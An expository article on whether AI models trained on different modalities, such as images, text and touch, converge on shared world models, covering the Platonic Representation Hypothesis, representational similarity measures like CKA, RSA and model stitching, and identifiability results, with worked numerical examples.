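# Whether AI systems with different sensors and tools share world models

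## What it means for two AI systems to share a world model

A language model learns from text, an image model from pixels, a chemistry model from atomic coordinates, and a robot from camera frames and joint readings. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience compare the internals of such systems to find out whether they end up with the same description of the world, and the published answers conflict. Some of the conflict is about evidence, but a fair amount of it arises because papers use the word "share" to mean different things.

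A red mug sits on a table next to a green apple. A camera records the scene as a grid of pixels, someone writes the caption "a red mug beside an apple", and a robot finger records how hard each object presses back. Suppose that one system learns from millions of such photographs, another from millions of such captions, and a third from millions of such touch recordings. All three have enough information to tell mugs from apples, since the handle affects both the pixels and the pressure readings, and the caption names both objects. The camera and the caption record that the mug is red, but the finger does not. The caption omits the apple's colour and the direction in which the handle points, and only the finger measures how firm the apple is. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjecture that models trained on different data and modalities are converging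 on one statistical model of reality. They concede that touch could convey shapes but not colours, and call this an important limitation.

Biologists have faced the same question about animals. Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), a Baltic German biologist, held that every organism lives in its own perceptual world, or Umwelt. As Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) summarize his view in *Back into Plato's Cave*, a tick's Umwelt consists of thermal gradients and a bat's of echoes. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to neural networks, whose Umwelt depends on architecture, training data and learning objective. Bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to humans, but echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can all detect a solid object in the way. Bosch and colleagues therefore expect some systems to share some of their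 representations.

### The basic terms

An observation channel is a sensor, type of data, or tool output through which a system receives information about the world. A modality is a type of data, such as images, text, audio or 3D coordinates. A telescope and a phone camera are two channels within one modality because both produce images. A tool is an external program or instrument that a model can call to get information (a weather lookup), change something (a command that switches on a kettle), or do both (a web browser).

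An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A model's representation consists of the vectors it assigns to its inputs and the similarities among them. Separately trained models can be compared by the relative positions of their vectors, but not usually by single coordinates, because coordinate 12 in one model has no particular reason to correspond to coordinate 12 in another. Huh and colleagues therefore describe a representation $f$ by its kernel, $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$, which gives the inner product of the vectors for each pair of inputs. An abstraction is what stays the same in a representation while details vary. If photographs of the same mug from the left, from above and in dim light all have vectors that are close together, the encoder has abstracted from viewpoint and lighting.

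"World model" has no settled meaning. Chu, Zhang and colleagues survey over 400 works in *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) and find that usage varies by field. In reinforcement learning, the term means learned rules for how one state follows another. In computer vision, it often means a generator of video or 3D scenes, and in work on language agents it can mean a simulation written in text. Ha and Schmidhuber did much to popularise the term with *World Models* (2018), in which a large network first learned a compressed representation of an environment in space and time, and a small controller then learned to act using that representation. Most of these uses fit a broad definition of a world model as what a system has learned about how the world is structured and how it changes, in a form usable for prediction.

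A state estimate is what a system currently takes to be the case. Chu and colleagues represent it separately from the world model. One component infers the present state from the observations and actions so far, $q(z_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t-1})$. The other predicts each state from the previous state and an action, $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t)$. Two household robots can have the same $p$, which predicts that mugs pushed off tables fall and break, and still differ on where a particular mug is because one robot's camera faces the wall. A better-placed camera would correct that robot's state estimate and could leave its world model unchanged.

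These definitions don't yet say how to find a world model inside a network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a test. Let $W$ be the world and $\alpha$ the observation function that turns it into data. Split the network at some layer, so that $f_1$ maps the data to internal vectors and $f_2$ maps those vectors to the output. The vectors contain a model $M$ of the world if a simple function $g$, typically a linear one, reads it off:

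$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi$ is an equally simple or at least human-interpretable simplification of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, $W$ is the living room and $M$ is the robot's position on a floor plan. The choice of $\varphi$ matters for any talk of sharing. Two vacuum cleaners might have the floor plan in common and nothing at all about the colour of the sofa.

Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model counts as learned only if no comparably simple function reads $M$ straight from the input. For instance, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding a map of the world inside a language model does not show that the network learned it. $M$ should also not be simply readable from the output, as it would be if the task were to report $M$. Finally, changing $M$ inside the network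 should change the output in the predicted way. In their example, a network learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and the activation of one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing that neuron at zero produced negative text, and fixing it at one produced positive text. The definition covers only states. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network can pass their test without being able to simulate what happens next.

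### Five senses of sharing

Claims that two systems share a world model, or a representation, come down to one of five things, here roughly from weak to strong:

1. Shared readout: a simple function recovers the same fact from the vectors of both systems.
2. Shared categories: both representations fall into the same broad groups.
3. Shared neighbours: for each item, the same other items lie closest.
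4. Shared distances: the whole arrangement matches, up to rotation and a uniform change of scale.
5. Interchangeable parts: the later layers of one system still work on vectors from the other.

Two models can support the same readouts but group objects into different categories. In an invented example, a tomato, a strawberry and a fire engine are red, and a lemon, a taxi and a school bus are yellow. Let $c$ be +1 for red and −1 for yellow, and let $t$ be +1 for fruit and −1 for vehicles. An image model places each object at $(3c, t)$, and a text model places it at $(c, 3t)$. A linear function can recover colour and kind from either model without error. But the objects cluster by colour in the image model and by kind in the text model.

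Two AI systems can represent the same categories but differ in which members of a category they place closest together. Koepke and colleagues illustrate this with cars. Given a large enough collection, a vision model's nearest neighbour for a car may be another car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same model of car, whatever its pose.

Two systems can agree on every item's nearest neighbours and still differ in their large-scale layout. For example, both might have identical tight clusters of animals, tools and vehicles, but one might place the vehicles next to the tools and the other next to the animals. Every item would have the same nearest neighbours in both systems, but most of the distances between clusters would differ.

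Even when the distances between representations are nearly equal in two models, parts of one model may not work in the other. Suppose model A stores three facts about photographs of kitchens along three independent directions, and the third fact, whether the stove is on, has a hundredth of the variance of the other two. Model B stores the first two facts in the same way but doesn't store the third. The distances between kitchens are almost identical in the two models, but a later layer of A that depends on whether the stove is on will fail on B's vectors.

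The ranking is loose at the top because, in practice, researchers test interchangeability with a small learned map between the two systems, and such a map can remove many of the differences between them. For the six objects, dividing the first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the second by 3 turns the image model's vectors into exactly the text model's. The two models have interchangeable parts in this sense, even though they categorize the objects differently. A successful exchange through a learned map is therefore strong evidence that usable information is present, but rather weak evidence about how a model arranges it.

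### The measures

Most published comparisons rest on one of four methods. The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures shared neighbours. For each item $i$, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in model A, $N_A(i)$, and in model B, $N_B(i)$, and take the share that appears on both lists. The score is the average over all $n$ items:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

For the six objects and $k = 2$, the lists are short enough to write out.

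| Object | Two nearest, image model | Two nearest, text model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | strawberry, fire engine | strawberry, lemon | 1 of 2 |
| Strawberry | tomato, fire engine | tomato, lemon | 1 of 2 |
| Fire engine | tomato, strawberry | taxi, school bus | 0 of 2 |
| Lemon | taxi, school bus | tomato, strawberry | 0 of 2 |
| Taxi | school bus, lemon | school bus, fire engine | 1 of 2 |
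| School bus | taxi, lemon | taxi, fire engine | 1 of 2 |

The shares add up to 2, and dividing by six objects gives 0.33. That looks like a modest degree of agreement until one works out what unrelated models would score. If the two lists for an item are independent, each neighbour on one list has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of turning up on the other, so the expected score is also $k/(n-1)$, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove. Here that is 2/5, or 0.40. The two models score below chance. With $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}024$, values common in this literature, chance is only about 0.0098, and a score of 0.1 would be ten times that. (Koepke and colleagues write the chance level as $k/n$, which makes no practical difference at this size.)

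The score ignores the order of the neighbours within each list, their distances, and everything beyond the $k$-th neighbour. Huh and colleagues chose it partly because they think the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, takes in the whole arrangement. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Their idea was to measure the similarity of every pair of examples within each model separately and then compare the two patterns of similarity. Put the vectors of model A in a matrix $X$ and those of model B in a matrix $Y$, with one row per item, and subtract the average from each column. Linear CKA is then

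$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. The two models may have vectors of different lengths, but they need the same number of matched items, a requirement that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) spells out.

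CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling but not stretching along one axis, so the two models of the six objects score only 976/3,024, or 0.32, although they hold the same information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features all change the raw score, so even representations that correspond exactly in the paper's sense need not score high. CKA can also give too high a score, because directions with large variance dominate the formula. The two kitchen models score above 0.9999, although one has no information about the stove. Raw CKA also has no fixed chance level, since the score of unrelated models rises with their width relative to the number of items.

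Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, came out of neuroscience. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a brain region or a model by the matrix of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli, which makes brains and models comparable without matching neurons to units. Each matrix contains $n(n-1)/2$ distinct distances, and a common form of RSA is the rank correlation between the two lists:

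$$\mathrm{RSA}=\rho_{\text{rank}}\big(\mathrm{list}(D_A),\ \mathrm{list}(D_B)\big)$$

The six objects give 15 distances and an RSA of 0.75. The RSA is high because the extreme distances match, with both models placing the tomato in almost the same position as the strawberry and far from the taxi. RSA ignores the coordinates and, in this rank form, the sizes of the distances. It also counts every pair equally. Among 1,024 items there are 523,776 pairs, and at most 2% connect an item to one of its ten nearest neighbours, so the fine ordering of similar items hardly affects the result.

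Neither CKA nor RSA compares the individual units of a network. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) argues that the two scores indicate how well one can read out a population of neurons, but not how the population is organised inside. A more important limitation for world models is that CKA, RSA and the neighbour score all compare how items are arranged and do not test prediction. Two models could arrange mugs, tables and floors identically and still predict different results from a push.

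Stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether parts of two models can work together. A small trainable map, usually a linear one plus a constant, connects the layers of model A up to some depth to the remaining layers of model B. Researchers train only the map, then run the hybrid on a task. If it does about as well as B, the later layers of B can use A's vectors. As Huh and colleagues describe, Moschella and colleagues stitched models without training a map. They used the pattern of similarities among inputs to connect the models, and an encoder trained on English then worked with a decoder trained on French. This is a harder test because no training can correct a mismatch.

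Stitching ignores how information is arranged in the vectors, along with anything that B's later layers do not use. How much it misses depends on how the map is trained. A map trained only for task performance can send A's vectors anywhere that yields the right label. The map can instead be trained to reproduce B's own vectors, which *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) finds to be a good compromise between comparing structure and comparing function. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that can be stitched together even though they rely on different visual cues for the same task, and it calls the resulting similarity misleading. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports success between layers that were not expected to be similar, with high accuracy in one direction but not the other. The kitchen models would show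 the same asymmetry, because A's vectors contain everything that B's later layers need, while B's vectors lack some of what A's later layers need.

### Why different modalities need paired items

Two image models can be compared on the same photographs, but an image model and a language model have no input in common, so comparing them requires a record of which caption belongs to which photograph. Without it, their nearest neighbours can't overlap, because the image model's are photographs and the language model's are captions. Giving each photograph and its caption the same item number turns both sets of neighbours into lists of numbers, which can overlap. CKA and RSA also need the pairing, because row 17 of one matrix has to describe the same thing as row 17 of the other. Huh and colleagues used images from Wikipedia paired with their captions. Gröger and colleagues deliberately shuffled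 such pairs to measure the score that remains when the photographs and captions are unrelated.

A score therefore depends on the set of pairs as well as the two models, and changing the set can change the score completely. For example, removing the lemon and the fire engine from the six objects takes away the two that could show the difference between a model that sorts by colour and one that sorts by kind. The remaining red things are all fruit and the remaining yellow things are all vehicles, so the two models produce the same arrangement. With $k = 1$, the neighbour score is now 1.0, against a chance level of 0.33, and CKA and RSA are also 1.0, even though neither model has changed.

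Real collections have the same problem, but it is harder to see. In a small and varied set, the nearest item to a taxi may be a bus because the set contains no other taxi, so two models can match only because the set offers nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues call such a set sparse. As the set fills with similar items, a fixed $k$ tests finer distinctions, so scores from a thousand pairs and from a million pairs measure different things even at the same $k$.

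The captions also matter. "A taxi" fits thousands of photographs, and each photograph has many correct captions, some of which mention the colour, the street or the weather. A data set that keeps one caption per photograph leaves out these other matches, and Koepke and colleagues argue that one-to-one pairing favours high scores. The red of the mug can count towards a match only if the person who wrote the caption mentioned it.

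## Why different sensors could lead to the same representation

Separately trained image and language models can arrange photographs and their captions in similar ways, even though neither model was trained to match the other. Huh and colleagues propose that this similarity comes from the world the data describe. Under their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the same events give rise to both the photographs and the text, so a model that becomes good at predicting either kind of data picks up the statistics of those events, and representations converge as models improve. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall, with training data corresponding to the shadows.

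The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that capable networks become alike, a possibility that Bansal and colleagues had named the "Anna Karenina scenario" in 2021, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. The second is that these networks come to share a statistical model of reality. Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second, because networks might also become alike if their builders keep making the same choices.

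### Three pressures

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell mugs from apples can use colour, size or the presence of a handle. If it also has to predict whether the object will roll, hold water or fit in a hand, most of these shortcuts fail, and the network needs something closer to the object's shape. More training data also reduces the number of workable representations, as do objectives that amount to many tasks at once, such as predicting the next word of arbitrary text.

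Another reason is capacity. If a best representation exists for a given objective, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, while two small networks may learn different approximations. Greater capacity helps two models converge only if their objectives have similar optima.

Capacity alone could also make models' representations diverge, since a network with a billion parameters can fit the same data in many ways. Huh and colleagues therefore add a bias toward simplicity to their explanation. Deep networks tend to find simple fits, partly because developers penalise large weights, though the tendency also appears without that penalty. They propose that it grows stronger as networks get larger.

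Huh and colleagues found evidence of convergence within a single modality. They compared 78 vision models on photographs of places, and the models that could solve more of 19 benchmark tasks agreed more with one another about which photographs were similar than the weaker models did. This result doesn't show which of the three pressures, if any, caused this agreement. As Huh and colleagues point out, models may also become alike because researchers aim for human-like performance and design for the same hardware.

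All three pressures are weaker across sensors than across image models. Training a touch-only robot on more tasks will never make it represent colour, because it fails any task that depends on colour. What counts as simple also depends on the input. The number of apples is very easy to read from the caption "three apples", but a vision model has to find each apple first. Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to systems that do many things. Specialised systems, such as a predictor of protein structure and a car that follows lanes, may have little in common.

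### From co-occurrence to a common kernel

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument set in an idealised world, and they offer its conclusion as one candidate for the representation that models converge to.

The world is a sequence of discrete events, $Z = (z_1, \dots, z_T)$, drawn from an unknown distribution $\mathbb{P}(Z)$. An event can be the state of the world at one moment. Each observation channel is a deterministic, one-to-one function from events to observations, so the same event always produces the same observation and different events produce different ones. A camera might produce $x$ and a microphone $y$ from the same $z$.

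Two observations co-occur if they fall within some time window of each other:

$$P_{\text{co}}(x_a,x_b)\ \propto \sum_{|t-t'|\le T_{\text{window}}}\mathbb{P}(X_t=x_a,\ X_{t'}=x_b).$$

A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. Some are positive pairs, which really did co-occur, and the rest are negative pairs, whose members come from unrelated times. The learner has to tell them apart using only the inner product of the two vectors that its encoder $f_X$ assigns. If a fraction $p$ of the pairs are positive, Bayes' rule gives the best possible log odds:

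$$\log\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid x_a,x_b)}{P(\text{negative}\mid x_a,x_b)}=\log\frac{P_{\text{co}}(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)}+\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two observations. It is 0 if they co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, positive if they co-occur more often, and negative if less often. The other term is a constant. So for a learner that reaches the optimum, the kernel $K_X$ of its encoder equals the PMI plus a constant:

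$$K_X(x_a,x_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b)+c_X.$$

InfoNCE, a popular variant in which the learner picks the true partner from a set of candidates, leads to the same kernel up to an offset and a scale.

The last step is short. A one-to-one function only renames events, and renaming things does not change how often they occur together. The PMI of two camera frames therefore equals the PMI of the two events behind them, and so does the PMI of the matching sounds:

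$$K_X(x_a,x_b)-c_X=\mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=K_Y(y_a,y_b)-c_Y.$$

The constants cancel in the distances, so any two events are the same distance apart in both encoders' representations. This is a strong form of sharing, since a rotation and a shift would turn one model's vectors into the other's, and CKA and the neighbour score would both be 1.

### The premises

The equality requires both learners to draw on the same events with the same frequencies and to use the same notion of "nearby", which they don't do in practice. Many image learners form positive pairs from two crops of one photograph, while text learners use neighbouring words or sentences. A crop puts a mug near a sink, but a sentence may put it near "coffee" and "Monday". Huh and colleagues found that colours get roughly the same layout from pixel co-occurrence as from text, so the two notions can agree at least in places.

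The derivation also assumes contrastive learners with enough data and successful optimisation. Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that networks trained to predict, such as language models, learn co-occurrence too, but the proof doesn't cover them.

The world must also be smooth enough for inner products to reproduce the PMI. Suppose a lamp switches between on and off with probability 0.9 at each step. "On" followed by "off" has a PMI of ln 1.8 = 0.59, and "on" followed by "on" has a PMI of ln 0.2 = −1.61. For any encoder, the squared distance between the two states is $K(\text{on},\text{on})+K(\text{off},\text{off})-2K(\text{on},\text{off})$, which here is −4.39 whatever constant one adds to the kernel. A squared distance can't be negative, so no encoder fits. A faster camera would solve the problem, because most consecutive frames would then show the lamp in the same state. Huh and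 colleagues prove that an exact fit exists if every event co-occurs with itself often enough and no two different events co-occur more often than chance. The second condition rules out pairs such as lightning and thunder, although an exact fit may exist without these conditions.

Even when every premise holds, the common kernel is not a complete world model, because it lacks the order of events and the actions that a transition model $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t)$ needs. The kernel contains pairwise co-occurrence statistics of $\mathbb{P}(Z)$, which are symmetric. One can tell from them that whole mugs and ceramic shards occur close together in time, but not which comes first.

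### A camera and a finger

The premise that most obviously fails is that the observation function is one-to-one. A finger, for example, gives the same reading for a red cube and a blue one. A small invented world shows how this affects the argument.

Suppose the world contains four equally common objects: a red cube, a blue cube, a red ball and a blue ball. At each step, the shape stays the same with probability 0.9 and the colour with probability 0.8, independently. Two observations co-occur if they are one step apart. For the camera, a red cube follows a red cube with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.25 by chance, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln(0.72/0.25) = 1.06. The finger detects only shape, and a cube follows a cube with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 by chance, so its PMI is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59.

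| Red cube paired with | Camera PMI | Touch PMI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | ln 2.88 = 1.06 | ln 1.8 = 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Blue cube | ln 0.72 = −0.33 | ln 1.8 = 0.59 | −0.92 |
| Red ball | ln 0.32 = −1.14 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | 0.47 |
| Blue ball | ln 0.08 = −2.53 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | −0.92 |

The camera's kernel equals the touch kernel plus a term that depends only on whether the colours match, so the two systems share only the shape part.

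The same numbers give the geometry. An ideal camera encoder places the four objects at the corners of a rectangle, with the cubes 2.10 from the balls and the red objects 1.67 from the blue ones. An ideal touch encoder places both cubes at one point and both balls at another, 2.10 away. Projecting the rectangle onto its shape axis gives the touch representation exactly, and nothing can be done in the other direction. (This world also shows that the smoothness conditions are stricter than necessary. They would require each object to co-occur with itself 525 times as often as chance, and 2.88 times turns out to be enough.)

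The camera's kernel splits into the touch kernel plus a colour kernel only if colour and shape change independently. Suppose that at each step nothing changes with probability 0.79, only the colour changes with probability 0.11, only the shape with 0.01, and both with 0.09. Shape still persists with probability 0.9 and colour with 0.8, so the touch kernel is the same as before. Subtracting it from the camera's kernel now leaves 0.56 for the red cube with itself and −1.61 for the red cube with the red ball. A colour kernel would give both pairs the same value, because the colours match in each. The camera still provides the shape information that the finger does, but that information is no longer a separate term in the camera's kernel.

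Huh and colleagues accept that their proof holds strictly only for one-to-one observations. They ask how language could convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". As a starting point for a more careful hypothesis, they suggest that the poorer representation can align with the richer one only up to a cap set by the mutual information between the two input signals and by the capacity of each model. They add that the cap may not matter much in practice, because CLIP, a pair of encoders trained together to match images with captions, does well on many purely visual tasks even though it is trained to capture only the information that images and text share. They also report that longer, more detailed captions raise image-text alignment scores, as expected if alignment is capped this way.

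The cap has no formula for turning bits into a score, and the example of the four objects suggests that a general one may not exist. Each camera frame carries two bits (shape and colour) and each touch reading carries one (shape), so the two channels have one bit in common. The CKA between the ideal encoders is 0.85, and the neighbour score with $k = 1$ is 1.0, because the nearest object to a red cube is the blue cube in both. If colour persists with probability 0.99 instead of 0.8, the channels still have exactly one bit in common, but the red and blue objects move further apart in the camera's representation. CKA falls to 0.43, and the neighbour score drops to 0 because the red cube's nearest neighbour is now the red ball. A low score between two sensors can therefore mean either that they share little or that one of them also records something else that is very stable.

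### What two partial views can both recover

The camera and finger encoders were assumed to be ideal. Researchers in causal representation learning study when an encoder can provably recover the hidden variables behind its data, which they call latent variables. If the data are $x = f(z)$, where $z$ are the latent variables and $f$ is nonlinear, independent samples of $x$ do not determine $z$ without further assumptions. For example, rotating two independent variables that follow the same bell curve gives two new variables with exactly the same distribution, so we cannot tell from the data which pair was the original. The same ambiguity affects other continuous distributions, because nonlinear functions can transform them into this form.

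A second view of the same object removes much of the ambiguity. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) split the latent variables into content $c$, which both views share, and style $s$, which can differ between them. Style may depend on content. The same smooth, invertible function produces both views, $x = f(c, s)$ and $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$, as when software crops or recolours a photograph. They prove that contrastive training recovers the content as a block, meaning that the encoder's output equals $h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The output therefore keeps all the information about the content and depends on nothing else.

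A camera and a microphone don't share a function $f$. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to this case, with a separate function for each modality and extra latent variables, such as background noise, that affect only one modality. Contrastive training on pairs still recovers the shared content as a block.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, allow any number of views, each depending on its own subset of the latent variables. Their example is a patient whose X-ray shows a broken bone, whose MRI scan shows the damage to nearby tissue, and whose blood sample may indicate an infection. For views $x_1, \dots, x_K$ and encoders $g_1, \dots, g_K$, they minimise

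$$\sum_{k<k'}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_k(x_k)-g_{k'}(x_{k'})\rVert\;-\;\sum_k H\big(g_k(x_k)\big).$$

The distance term penalises an encoder for any output that the other encoders cannot match from their own views, which removes everything private to one sensor. The entropy term $H$ rewards varied outputs. Without it, every encoder could output the same constant and agree perfectly. At the minimum, each encoder recovers exactly the latent variables that all the views have in common. (The proof assumes that the number of shared variables is known, and a longer version of the method drops that assumption.)

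More sensors allow finer distinctions between properties. Suppose a camera records shape, size and colour, a finger records shape, size and firmness, and a sonar records size and firmness. The camera and the finger share shape and size, while the camera and the sonar share only size. Yao and colleagues prove that if two such blocks of shared properties have been recovered, their overlap (here, size) can always be recovered too. Removing size from the first block isolates shape if shape and size are independent. Merging two blocks into one requires their overlap and both remainders to be mutually independent.

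In simulations with four views and six independent latent variables, the learned representations predicted the shared variables almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 1$) and the unshared ones not at all ($R^2 \approx 0$). Yao and colleagues warn that $R^2$ is harder to interpret when latent variables are related, because an unshared variable that depends on a shared one can also be predicted.

The guarantees rest on fairly demanding conditions.

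| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each observation determines all the latent variables that affect it | If an apple hides the mug's handle, no encoder can recover the handle's direction from the pixels |
| Latent variables vary freely, with no combinations ruled out | If every cube is red, "cube" and "red" are the same variable in the data |
| Every style variable sometimes differs between paired views | If the lighting never differs, an encoder can keep it as if it were content |
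| Both views record the same object at the same time | The training objective has no pairs to compare |
| Latent variables are continuous and data are unlimited | The proofs do not apply, and only experiments support the method |

The requirement for paired data matters most here. These encoders agree because they are trained to agree on each pair. The theorems show that data from two sensors have a recoverable common part and identify it, but they don't predict that an image model and a touch model trained in separate laboratories will find that part on their own. Yao and colleagues list as an open problem the case where overlapping views were not recorded together, such as measurements from different experiments at different times.

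The guarantee also constrains geometry only weakly. Two encoders trained together produce matching vectors, but a second training run may recover the same content through a different map $h$, which can bend and stretch the space and so change which objects are neighbours.

### Latent variables that any equivalent model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment without joint training. The agents make identical predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable Bob uses.

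Both agents' latent variables must satisfy mediation, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the latent variable is known. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that $X_1$ alone is enough to determine it and so is $X_2$ alone:

$$\Lambda^A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in a distant chunk.

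In one direction of the proof, Bob's mediating variable must carry whatever $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. A redundant variable is something they have in common, so Bob's variable determines it. For the other direction, suppose Bob uses $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, which is allowed because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent once $X_1$ is known. Alice's variable then has to be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have used $X_2$, so it has to be a function of $X_2$ as well. If Alice's variable is not redundant, Bob can therefore make a permissible choice that does not determine it.

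Suppose Alice and Bob each have a robot with a camera and a finger, and let $X_1$ be the image of an object and $X_2$ its feel. If colour and firmness are unrelated among objects of the same shape, shape is a natural latent, and both robots must represent it in some form. But a tomato becomes redder and softer as it ripens, so its colour predicts its firmness even when we know its shape, and shape no longer mediates between image and feel. Shape and ripeness together would explain the relationship, but neither the image nor the feel reveals ripeness exactly. No exact natural latent exists, so the guarantee of a shared representation no longer applies.

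The theorem's conclusion still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The majority result is nearly always the same in both batches, unless the coin is close to fair. Given one batch, the remaining uncertainty about the other's majority averages 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that, given the bias, the remaining uncertainty about the majority result is at most about 0.12 bits.

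The theorem requires both agents to predict the same observables, which is the main obstacle for systems with different sensors. A robot with only a camera and a robot with only a finger share observables only where both can register the same event, such as an object rolling away. The theorem also allows the function from Bob's variable to Alice's to be arbitrarily complicated, so it guarantees that Bob's variable contains the information in Alice's, but not that a linear readout would find it. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to converge on natural latents because a system with limited bandwidth benefits from the smallest variable that links its observations. They present this as an intuition, and the proofs don't depend on it.

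### Varying what two channels share

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested the effect of unequal information. They built artificial pairs of modalities from binary features and trained a separate encoder on each modality to predict a label. Eight features determined the label, and the pairs ranged from both modalities containing all eight to each containing a different four. They also passed the second modality through an invertible network, which changed its form but preserved its information. They trained encoders with one to ten layers on this transformed modality and took the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.

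The maximum alignment across encoders fell as the number of unshared features rose. When the modalities shared most of the relevant information, deeper encoders undid the scrambling and alignment improved. When much of the information was unshared, extra depth still improved performance but no longer reliably raised alignment, which is a problem for a simple reading of the capacity argument.

A small example from the paper helps explain why. Two modalities share one bit, and each also has a private bit. The label is 1 if either the shared bit or the first modality's private bit is 1. A model of the second modality that predicts the label from the shared bit gets two of the eight possible combinations wrong. A model of the first modality can get all eight right, but only by representing its private bit, which makes it less like the other model. When all the information was shared, alignment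 and performance rose together. As the unshared part grew, the typical correlation between them fell toward zero, and with more than three unshared features it was sometimes negative.

These were small networks trained on a single label, and that training gives no incentive to keep information irrelevant to the label. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a cap exists than of how high it is for general-purpose models. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also repeated the test on large models, using Wikipedia images and captions with some of the characters deleted or some of the pixels replaced with noise. The best alignment fell again. This evidence is weaker because garbled text and noisy images are unlike the models' training data, so the models may have processed them badly.

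Their results on existing data sets are more varied. One set pairs images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits. The images and recordings share only the digit, but the task requires nothing else, and alignment correlated with performance at 0.94 for the vision models and 0.97 for the audio models. In four sets of video clips labelled for emotion, sentiment, humour or sarcasm, the correlations ran from −0.38 to 0.53. The handwriting and the voice also contain plenty of private information, so the correlation seems to depend on whether the task rewards a model for using that information.

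*To Align or Not to Align* (2025) reports that adding a training term to force representations together can hurt performance when most of the useful information is specific to one modality. When the information is partly shared and partly specific, the term helps up to an optimal strength.

### Co-occurrence and reality

The PMI argument has a gap that better data would not close, because the two ideal encoders share only a table of how often things occur together. *Reality and Practice* accepts the measurements and mathematics of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis but argues that the Platonic conclusion goes beyond them. Kernels compare items only with one another, and the derivation ends in a statistic of the distribution that generated the data. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper instead interprets categories as useful compressions and the common geometry as a snapshot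 of a changing human practice that ties images and words together under physical constraints.

In a footnote, Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" might be only an index that links observations, in which case the joint distribution over those indices would itself be the Platonic reality. The theorem still holds under that reading, but it shows only that two channels that relabel the same sequence have the same statistics.

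*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. If a mental state occurs in response to horses and also to cows on dark nights, what makes it represent horses rather than horses-or-cows-in-the-dark? Likewise, the finger's vector for a cube could stand for "cube" or for "red cube or blue cube", and the kernel doesn't determine which. Without such a criterion, according to the paper, one may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation.

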